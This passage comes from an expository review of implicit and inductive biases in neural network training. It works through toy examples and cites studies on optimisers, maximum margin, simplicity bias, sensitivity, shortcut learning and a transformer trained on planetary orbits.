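$$\frac{w_2}{\varepsilon} = \left(\frac{w_1}{\varepsilon}\right)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_1 = \sqrt{\varepsilon\, w_2}.$$

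As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $w_1$ goes to 0 and $w_2$ to 2.5. Training that starts at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ ends at about (0.016, 2.49). The limit (0, 2.5) has the smallest sum of absolute values of all the solutions that fit equally well, because each unit of $w_2$ adds twice as much to the answer as a unit of $w_1$.

Sign-based descent ignores the size of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. Here both slopes have the same sign, so the weights rise together as $(c, c)$. They fit when $3c = 5$, at about (1.67, 1.67), provided the steps shrink near the end to avoid overshooting. This solution keeps the larger of the two weights as small as possible. If neither weight exceeds $m$, the output can't exceed $3m$, so an output of 5 requires at least one weight of 5/3 or more.

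| Method | Solution | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Largest weight | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | (1, 2) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, with squared parameters started near zero | (0, 2.5) | 6.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sign-based descent from zero | (1.67, 1.67) | 5.56 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

All three models have zero error, but their predictions differ for the new input (1, 0), where the prediction is $w_1$. Someone could work out the prediction exactly from the model's form, the data, the objective and the training procedure, but not from the first three alone.

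Adam, a standard optimiser for large networks, divides each weight's slope by a running measure of that slope's recent size. On this problem the division removes the factor of 2 between the slopes, so Adam started from zero also ends at (1.67, 1.67). *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) cites Bernstein and Newhouse for the result that many optimisers amount to gradient descent with a different measure of step length.

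The squared-parameter case is harder to classify. It uses ordinary gradient descent and changes only how the weights are written, but with very small steps we could get the same path by keeping the original weights and multiplying each slope by $4w$. Pascanu and colleagues make the same point about power-propagation, a method that raises each parameter to a power greater than one. Small weights then hardly move, and training leaves many of them near zero, where a developer can delete them with little loss in performance. They argue that changing the optimiser would achieve the same effect more simply. So whether a bias belongs to the architecture or the optimiser depends partly on how we choose to describe the system.

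### Weight decay and the starting point

Gradient descent reaches (1, 2) only because it starts at zero. If it starts at (3, 0), it ends at (3.4, 0.8) and predicts 3.4 for the new input. Every update is a multiple of (1, 2), so training never changes the part of the starting weights at right angles to (1, 2). For the start at (3, 0), that part is (2.4, −1.2), and adding it to (1, 2) gives the final weights.

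Weight decay is an explicit bias against large weights. It adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to the loss, and gradient descent then ends at $(c, 2c)$ with $c = 5/(5+\lambda)$. If λ is 0.5, the weights are about (0.91, 1.82) and the model outputs 4.55 on its training example, so the penalty makes the fit slightly worse. As λ shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches (1, 2), or (0, 2.5) if the penalty is on the weights' absolute values instead. An explicit penalty can therefore favour the same solution as an implicit bias, but it is written into the objective, and its result doesn't depend on the starting weights.

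It works slowly, though. With λ at 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, each step removes 5% of the leftover from the start. After ten steps the model fits about as well as it ever will, but 60% of the leftover remains. It takes about 100 steps to bring that below 1%.

### Maximum margin

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs and assigns one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. The data are linearly separable if some weights classify every training example correctly. The usual logistic loss on a correctly classified example is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the absolute value of the sum. This loss shrinks as $s$ grows but never reaches zero. On separable data, training therefore has no exact solution at which to stop, and gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, even though only their direction affects the classification.

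*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that under gradient descent the direction of the weights tends to that of the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes maximum margin as playing the part in classification that the smallest sum of squared weights plays in regression.

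Their illustration includes positive examples at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and negative examples at the same points reflected through the origin. Weights of (4, 0) classify all four correctly, but with a margin of only 0.5. The two positive examples have scores of 2 and 6. An example's influence on the next update falls with its score $s$, roughly as $e^{-s}$, so the lower-scoring example has about 50 times the influence of the other, and the update turns the weights towards it. The weights settle in the direction (1, 1), where both examples have the same score and the margin is about 1.41.

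The theorem requires separable data, a linear model whose boundary passes through the origin, a small enough fixed step size, and a smooth, always decreasing loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. Unlike the regression result, it holds from any starting point. Losses with much heavier tails do not lead to the maximum margin. Adam did not lead to it either in a test where Soudry and colleagues ran it for two million passes through the data.

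The direction of the weights also converges very slowly. After $t$ steps the loss is proportional to $1/t$, but for almost all datasets the gap between the current direction and the final one shrinks only as $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss a thousandfold but only roughly halves the gap.

This helps to explain why a deep network's loss on held-out data can rise while its error falls. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the training data, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The larger weights had made the network more confident, including about its remaining mistakes. A developer watching only the held-out loss would have thought the network was getting worse and stopped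 training.

The proof doesn't cover a deep network whose layers are all being trained. According to the essay *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a power of that number. They also saw margins keep growing on digits and photographs after the networks had fitted their training data. But a preference for certain weights doesn't by itself establish a preference for certain functions. Soudry and colleagues note that a non-linear network may have many equivalent maximum-margin solutions, and they expect further biases to determine which one training reaches.

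### Estimating a bias nobody can derive

For most real training procedures, no one can derive the implicit bias on paper. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it. They treat the trained weights as if they minimised the loss plus some unknown penalty. At that minimum, the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel. The slopes of the loss are easy to compute, so one can look for a penalty whose slopes cancel them.

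We can try this on the one-equation model. If we stop gradient descent after two steps, the weights are (0.75, 1.5) and the error is −1.25, so the penalty would need slopes of 1.25 and 2.5. Weight decay has slopes of $0.75\lambda$ and $1.5\lambda$, which match when λ is 5/3 (about 1.67). Stopping early therefore gives the same weights as training to the end with weight decay of that strength. Rudoler and colleagues report that their method recovers this known effect of early stopping, as well as penalties they had added themselves. They also used it to estimate how far dropout, which switches off random units during training, acts like weight decay in deep networks.

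The user has to propose the form of the penalty, and a wrong form can still score well. A penalty on absolute values has the same slope, λ, for both positive weights, so it can't match both 1.25 and 2.5. The best single value of λ still scores 0.9 on the measure of fit that Rudoler and colleagues use, where 1 is perfect. They recommend checking the estimated penalty by retraining with it, and here that reveals the error, because retraining gives weights of about (0, 2.03) instead of (0.75, 1.5).

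The method detects biases that pull training away from the slope of the loss, but misses those that come from the starting point and the shape of the problem. Gradient descent selected (1, 2) from infinitely many solutions, yet the estimated penalty there is zero, because the slopes of the loss are zero and there is nothing to cancel. Comparing each update with the slope at that moment doesn't help, since plain gradient descent follows the slope exactly.

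### How long networks remember their initial weights

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues measured how the starting point affects networks of realistic design. They trained ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and varied the scale of its random initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples at each step, the network always fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but its accuracy on test images ranged from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 barely changed the gap.

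Under the same conditions, Adam, its variant AdamW and the newer optimiser Muon had gaps of only 4 to 5 percentage points. It would be wrong to conclude that SGD cannot forget its start. The learning rate, or step size, was deliberately low, and Das and colleagues found several ways to close the gap:

| Training with SGD | Gap, batches of 16 | Gap, batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
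| Learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Learning rate 0.01 with an explicit penalty on squared weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A well-tuned standard recipe, which also included momentum and data augmentation, removed the gap entirely and reached 94.2% accuracy.

The one-equation model behaves similarly. It fits its training example long before weight decay has removed what remains of the initial weights, and how much remains depends on the strength of the weight decay multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Das and colleagues use that product to measure forgetting by weight decay. To measure forgetting through the randomness of small batches, they sum the squared learning rates and divide by the batch size, so large batches slow this kind of forgetting.

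These findings don't contradict the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, under which the starting point eventually has no influence, because the theorem covers linear models and allows for extremely slow convergence. But the theorem is little help in predicting the network a developer actually gets. The experiments cover one collection of photographs, one family of networks and one property of the initial weights, their scale. They still show that two networks can have identical training accuracy and differ by 26 points in accuracy on new images.

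### Differences that accuracy does not measure

Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed and test accuracy, and too little by the kind of solution they produce. One of their examples concerns forgetting, which matters to anyone who wants to correct a trained model. Suppose the model with weights (1, 2) is trained on one new example, input (1, 0) with answer 3. Gradient descent changes the weights to (3, 2), because only $w_1$ affects the new answer. The model then fits the new example but outputs 7 instead of 5 on the old one, input (1, 2), although weights of (3, 1) would have fitted both.

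Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits, two classes at a time, discarding the earlier images as they went. With Adam, the network ended with high accuracy only on the last pair. With Shampoo, which also accounts for how changing one weight affects the slope of the loss for the others, the network lost only part of its accuracy on the earlier pairs. In a related test, networks learned three scrambled versions of the digits in turn. Shampoo's representations occupied fewer dimensions than those of SGD or AdamW from the same initial weights. Pascanu and colleagues think this leaves more room for later learning.

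They present these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a tested method, and results on tiny digit networks may not carry over to large models. Their practical argument is stronger. A developer who fine-tunes a large pretrained model can't redesign its architecture but can choose the optimiser, so the optimiser's bias is one of the few the developer can still adjust.

### Networks found by guessing

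Although different training procedures have led to different solutions so far, the optimiser may not be what makes networks generalise. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested this by removing gradient descent. Their guess-and-check procedure draws all the weights at random, repeatedly, until the network classifies every training example correctly. On small training sets, the networks it found were about as accurate on new examples as those trained with SGD. Random guessing seldom finds solutions that generalise badly, even though they exist, as the same researchers showed by deliberately training networks to fit 11 training examples and fail on five test examples.

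Guessing doesn't have this advantage in the one-equation model. If we draw both weights evenly from between −3 and 3 and keep the pairs that almost satisfy the equation, the predictions for (1, 0) spread evenly from −1 to 3. A neural network is different because many settings of its weights compute the same function, and some functions, often simple ones, take up far more of the space of weights than others. The volume hypothesis is the claim that good solutions take up most of the space of weights that fit the data.

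Guess-and-check takes too many tries to run on a training set of ordinary size, which severely limits these experiments. A random labelling matches 16 two-way labels once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 labels once in about 4.3 billion.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a flaw in it. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights, drawn from between −1 and 1. This made the network's outputs so large that the loss almost vanished as soon as the network fitted its data, and SGD effectively stopped. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart. With the large initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guessing did not improve,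 because rescaling a layer of these networks doesn't change their classifications.

Running SGD from networks found by guessing also improved nearly all of them. As networks became wider, SGD's solutions got better while the guessed ones stayed about the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Greater depth made the guessed solutions worse and never clearly improved SGD's, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, at least for such small training sets.

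Their figures support a modest version of each side's claim. A coin toss would get 50% right, so the guessed networks achieved about 70% of SGD's advantage over chance, and an explanation of generalisation that relies only on gradient descent must be incomplete. But SGD made fewer than a quarter as many errors as the guessed networks, so its bias is also important.

Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified network that has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. They proved that, for activation functions such as tanh, guess-and-check gets worse as the network widens, until it does no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. Earlier proofs had shown that gradient descent does well on such problems. Adding layers instead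 improves guess-and-check, and in a purely linear version it becomes perfect as the number of layers grows. Peleg and Hein had found that depth hurts generalisation, but they tested ordinary networks on very little data.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a more favourable result for networks that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ explains the data, and we draw a larger one, of width $W$ and depth $D$, at random from all those that fit $n$ examples. The larger network's error rate is at most about $wdWD/n$, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is because the small network fits inside the large one in very many slightly different ways, which together outweigh the solutions that generalise badly. For a small network of width 5 and depth 2 inside one of width 100 and depth 10, the product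 $wdWD$ is 10,000, although the large network has more than 90,000 weights. This does not conflict with the result of Alexander and colleagues, since the bound also grows with $W$ and becomes useless if the network widens while the number of examples stays fixed.

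## Why neural networks prefer simple functions

Measuring how much of the space of weights each function takes up is nearly impossible for a network that classifies photographs, but possible for one with very few inputs. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured it for a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1.

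### Drawing the weights at random

A function of seven such inputs is a table with 2⁷ = 128 rows and an output of 0 or 1 in each, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, with about 2,000 weights and constants, and could represent almost all of these functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew all the weights at random, recorded the network's 128 outputs as a string of zeros and ones, and repeated this up to ten billion times. The share of draws that produce a particular string estimates that function's prior probability, before any training.

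If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice in ten billion draws would be less than one in 10¹⁸. In fact, some functions came up constantly. The frequency of the $r$-th most common function was close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r},$$

which is about 1.1% for the most common function and one in 89,000 for the thousandth. Extended to the rarest function, the formula implies that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws reveal almost nothing about functions much rarer than one in ten billion. The distribution from which the weights came made little difference.

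To check whether the high-probability functions were simple, Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure from data compression. The method reads a function's string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it is no longer a copy of something earlier. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times the logarithm of the string's length. That logarithm is 7 here. The function that copies the last input gives the string 0101…, which splits into three words (0, 1, and a remainder that repeats what came before), so its complexity is 3 × 7 = 21. An irregular string splits into many more words. All the high-probability functions had low complexity.

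The measure depends on the order of the rows. In the usual order, a function that copies the first input also scores 21, but one that copies the third scores 28, although the functions differ only in which input they copy. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore tried other measures, including the length of the shortest logical expression for the function, and found the same pattern.

A linear classifier shows how simple functions can be common. Suppose it has seven weights and no constant, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If all the weights are negative, it outputs 0 in every row. When each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens on average once in 128 draws, whereas a uniform draw from all the tables would produce that function once in 2¹²⁸. The sizes of the weights don't matter, so a large region of weight space gives the same function.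 The weights must meet many more conditions to produce an irregular table.

The general argument comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a broad class of procedures that turn random inputs into outputs, the probability of an output with complexity $K$ is at most $2^{-aK+b}$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the procedure but not on the output. The procedure must be simple, and many inputs must lead to the same output. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions. The bound implies that any strong bias in a network must favour simple functions, but it doesn't prove that the network is biased.

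### Weakening the preference

Networks could prefer simple functions without that preference being the reason they generalise. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this by looking for a way to weaken the preference and see whether generalisation suffered. The preference is hard to change in most networks, but it can be weakened in networks with the tanh activation function by increasing the spread of their random initial weights. This moves the networks into a chaotic regime, in which each layer magnifies small differences between inputs until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs. In the limit of infinite depth, width and spread, every function becomes equally likely.

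Mingard and colleagues used ten-layer networks on the same seven-input problem, with a spread of either 1 or 8. They trained the networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 rows until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with a spread of 8 generalised much worse than those with a spread of 1. They usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the networks with a spread of 1 most often learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit the 64 training rows did no better than chance.

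Even with the weakened preference, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function at a spread of 8. This was not enough, because complex functions are so numerous. If there are $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$ and each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has the same total probability. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.9K}$, a particular function of complexity 20 is still about 10²⁷ times as likely as a particular function of complexity 120, but the network is 1,024 times as likely to compute some function of complexity 120 as some function of complexity 20.

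At a spread of 1, the measured prior was close to this exact cancellation. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, gives this point more emphasis, arguing that networks prefer simple functions just strongly enough to offset the growth in the number of functions with complexity. That would explain why being able to express complex functions does so little harm. When Mingard and colleagues discarded all solutions above a chosen complexity, the error of the networks with a spread of 1 hardly changed, as long as the target function was within the limit.

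Changing the initial weights also changes how training proceeds, so the lost accuracy could have come from the optimiser. A calculation without gradient descent tested this by combining the prior, measured by random draws, with a term for how well functions of each complexity fit the training rows. It predicted the main features of what trained networks learned, at both spreads of initial weights and for several targets. Here again, knowing the prior makes a model's behaviour easier to predict. The same loss of accuracy appeared in networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs, though those networks are too large for the full calculation.

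Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all, not the improvements from tuning the optimiser or the architecture. This restriction matters because Peleg and Hein's comparison with guessing showed that the optimiser also makes a large difference.

### Sensitivity

A simpler way to measure complexity is to ask how easily the output changes. The sensitivity of a function at a given row is the number of inputs that would change the output if we flipped them one at a time, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all rows. For seven inputs:

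| Function | Calculation | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | No flip changes the output | 0 |
| Copy one input | Only that input matters, in every row | 1 |
| Majority of the inputs | 4 flips matter in each of the 70 rows with three or four 1s, none elsewhere: 280/128 | 2.19 |
| A function chosen at random | Each flip changes the output half the time, on average | 3.5 |
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd?) | Every flip changes the output, in every row | 7 |

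Random networks mostly compute functions of low sensitivity, and Mingard and colleagues cite evidence of this for transformers as well as for simpler networks.

Parity separates the two meanings of simplicity because it has a very short description but the highest possible sensitivity. It is so hard for networks to learn that, in Mingard and colleagues' experiments, they could do worse than chance on rows left out of training. A preference for low sensitivity explains this. For any row, all seven rows that differ from it in one input have the opposite parity, so a learner that gives a left-out row the same output as its neighbours in the training set will get that row wrong.

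Transformers have a further difficulty with parity because attention averages over the inputs. If a transformer attends equally to seven inputs, the average is the number of 1s divided by seven. Later layers can compute majority by checking whether this average is above one half, but to compute parity they have to reverse the output each time the average rises by 1/7. With 700 inputs, they would have to reverse it 700 times, at steps of 1/700. Suitable weights exist, but a small change to them spoils the answer. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proved in 2024 that transformers whose output depends on many parts of a long input occupy isolated points in the space of weights, which training has little chance of reaching. The difficulty largely disappears if the model can write down a running result after each input, since each step then depends on only two bits.

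### The order of learning

Networks tend to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones, which is called spectral bias. Suppose the data are a slow wave with a fine ripple on top. In the simplest models of training, each component's error shrinks by a fixed percentage at every step, and the percentage is larger for the slow wave. If the percentage is 10% for the wave and 0.1% for the ripple, after 50 steps 0.5% of the wave's error remains, compared with 95% of the ripple's. After 5,000 steps, less than 1% of the ripple's error remains.

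Spectral bias determines when a network learns something, and has a large effect on the final function only if training stops early. The preference for low sensitivity is already present in untrained networks, and affects what the network does on inputs the training data don't cover, however long training lasts. The two are easy to confuse because they often favour the same functions. Both work against parity, for example, which is the most rapidly varying function of seven binary inputs and also the most sensitive. Mingard and colleagues cite several studies which found that gradient descent learns simpler functions first, by various measures of complexity.

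### Tuning the preference to the task

A developer can also change a network's preferences by changing its activation functions. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* to test whether one transformer design suits every task. They replaced the standard activation function, GeLU, which is a smooth relative of ReLU, with a chain of short line segments and let training adjust its shape. They did much the same with softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights.

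An adjustable function can adapt to one particular network and be useless in another. Teney and colleagues therefore trained eight networks at once, with different initial weights but shared functions. They fitted the weights to one part of the data and the functions to another. Then they froze the functions and trained new networks from scratch, so any improvement had to come from the changed bias.

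On eight small tasks, such as adding numbers, copying a sequence and checking whether brackets balance, the tuned networks learned faster, generalised better or gave more consistent results. Training was two to three times as fast for addition of four-digit numbers and for nested arithmetic. But the designs rarely worked for other tasks. They transferred mostly between closely related tasks, such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed, and many did worse than the standard transformer on tasks they were not tuned for.

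The gains on language were much smaller. The best designs changed next-token prediction accuracy on a collection of children's stories by between −0.1 and +2.4 percentage points, depending on model size. Designs tuned on one text collection worked about equally well on others. Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard transformer suits natural language better than code, and is poorly suited to algorithmic tasks.

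In a larger follow-up, *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for differences among the kinds of data that language models learn from. They trained more than 6,000 small models, with 40 to 120 million parameters, on seven datasets of ordinary text, code and mathematics questions. The tuning stage passed only 128 numbers to a new model, describing the shapes of two functions. Designs tuned for a given dataset outperformed the standard transformer on that dataset in all seven cases. Designs tuned on language were about as good as the standard transformer on mathematics, but designs tuned on mathematics were worse than it on language and code.

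Tuned functions raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points in a model trained on all 56 types of question in the mathematics data, and by 3.5 to 7.5 points in models that were each trained on a single type. This suggests that a general model loses some performance by using the same bias for every type of question.

Teney and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit exists before training. They left nearly all the weights at their random initial values and trained only the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back. A four-layer model scored 22.3% on a subset of the mathematics questions with standard functions and 39.5% with tuned ones. When they trained all the weights, the scores were 86.2% and 87.0%. So the tuned functions made useful computations more common among random networks, but training all the weights removed most of the difference.

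These results qualify Goldblum and colleagues' argument that one broad bias can serve many real problems. Such a bias works quite well for language, and the remaining gains from adjusting it may disappear in larger models, which neither study tested. But small changes in the bias make a large difference in arithmetic.

### Universal induction or soft constraints

Researchers disagree about how to interpret this preference for simplicity. On one view, neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction from the 1960s. It gives every possible computer program a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, discards the programs that conflict with the data, and predicts with a weighted mixture of the rest. No computer can carry this out in full, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. But the prior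 has the same form as the one Mingard and colleagues measured.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that something like a preference for simple functions is the only known answer to the problem of which bias to learn with. Experience can't solve this problem, because inferring from a bias's past success that it will succeed again is itself learning from examples and needs a bias of its own. The paper illustrates this with a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that return it unchanged survive. After three days, every survivor handles those three numbers correctly. If the original population contained all functions equally, the survivors do no better than chance on a new number on day four.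 Selection produces generalisation only if the population started with more of some functions than others, for example because simple mechanisms form more easily.

The usual objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, so almost any preference can count as a preference for simplicity in some language. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and replace simplicity with accessibility, meaning how short a program is for someone who can already use all the information available at the time. They prove that another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. They also say there is preliminary evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate the ideal.

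The more modest view is that a network's preferences are soft constraints, such as low sensitivity, that happen to suit language and many other kinds of data. The tuning experiments support this view, because a universal prior should not need a different activation function for each type of arithmetic. There is also evidence that the constraints suit human language in particular. Teney and colleagues cite a finding by Kallini and colleagues that transformers learn natural grammars more easily than complex artificial ones.

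The constraints also depend on how a model is trained. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) discuss how models learn to turn statements into questions. Changing "The dog can run" to "Can the dog run?" fits both the rule "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and the rule "move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front". The two rules produce different questions from "The dog that can bark will run". In 2018 work they cite, recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, learned the first rule, which is wrong. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic objective, and their models learned the correct rule. Futrell and Mahowald take this as one sign that language models can learn the hierarchical structure of sentences and do not simply rely on word order.

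Parity is the hardest case for the universal view. A very short program computes it, so a universal prior should make it easy to learn, yet networks can do worse than chance on it. Ebtekar and colleagues' claim could still hold, because it is about systems that can reason in many steps, and such systems can compute parity one input at a time. But soft constraints seem to describe what a single network learns from its training data better than a universal prior does.

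### When the simple rule is the wrong one

Sometimes a simple rule fits all the training data but isn't the rule people wanted the network to learn. Robert Geirhos and colleagues called this shortcut learning in a 2020 review. In one of their examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays but did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal marker in the image, and used this to predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. Mingard and colleagues regard such failures as secondary to the question of why networks generalise at all, but they matter to anyone who relies on the network.

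The same thing can happen with seven inputs. Suppose the true rule is majority, but all the training rows come from the 84 in which the first input agrees with the majority. Copying the first input fits these rows perfectly and has a sensitivity of 1, compared with 2.19 for majority. A learner that chooses the less sensitive rule will get all 44 other rows wrong. Testing it on held-out rows from the same 84 won't reveal these errors, because both rules are right on all of them.

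Adding one of the 44 rows to the training data rules out pure copying, but the learner can treat that row as an exception. Copying with a single exception has an average sensitivity of only 1.08, which is still lower than majority's. If no two of the added rows differ in just one input, majority becomes the less sensitive choice only when there are at least 16 of them.

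## A transformer that predicts orbits without learning gravity

Two quite different rules can predict planetary orbits equally well, just as copying and majority predict the held-out rows equally well. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse, which lets an astronomer predict where the planet will be. Isaac Newton's later law of gravitation predicts the same positions from the force between the planet and the sun, and also applies to problems that don't involve orbits. A model that predicts orbits well might have learned either rule, or something else.

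Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict orbits and then tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ICML 2025).

### Accurate orbits and five wrong laws

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so a model could predict a planet's next position by predicting the next tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

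In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the state, which determines everything that happens next. The force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is a simple function of that state:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

A network that relied on the state should therefore need few examples to learn to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples of the network's predictions:

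| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 4 | $\sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't contain $r$, so they imply that gravity is equally strong at every distance. To check that symbolic regression could find the right law, Vafa and colleagues built an "oracle" with access to the true state. It predicted each force by averaging the true forces at the two most similar training points. The regression on the oracle's predictions returned Newton's law for all five samples.

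All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes one function. Vafa and colleagues describe the transformer as behaving as if it had constructed a different law for each sample. It seems more likely that no short formula fits the function, and that symbolic regression found five different poor approximations of it. Under either interpretation, the network had not learned Newton's law.

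Unlike the transformer, the oracle was given the masses. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the transformer could not work out $m_1$ from the positions. Two labelled points from each test system partly made up for this disadvantage, since only the distance changes within a system. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions carry information about both masses. Its predictions gave $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is also wrong.

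### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one function of the state. To test more generally whether a model learns new tasks in terms of the state, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner does well on every possible function, so the functions that a learner tends to arrive at from little data reveal its bias. The simplest version of the probe has five steps:

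1. Choose a postulated world model, which is a rule that assigns every input to a state. In a board game, for example, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the resulting board.
2. Give every state a random answer, 0 or 1, and build a dataset of 100 inputs with the answers for their states.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
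4. Repeat with new random answers until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

The probe does not measure accuracy, because many ways of extending the answers to new states are consistent with the world model. It measures whether the model treats inputs in the same state alike and inputs in different states differently. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state of input $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the prediction for $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two scores are

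$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is how often two inputs in different states get different predictions.

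Suppose there are four inputs, two in state A and two in state B, and two fine-tuned copies of a model:

| | Input 1 (A) | Input 2 (A) | Input 3 (B) | Input 4 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions after dataset 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictions after dataset 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each dataset has two same-state pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4). Both pairs match after dataset 1, but only the second matches after dataset 2, so R-IB is 3/4, or 0.75. Each dataset also has four pairs in different states. All four differ after dataset 1, but only the two that include input 1 differ after dataset 2, so D-IB is 6/8, also 0.75.

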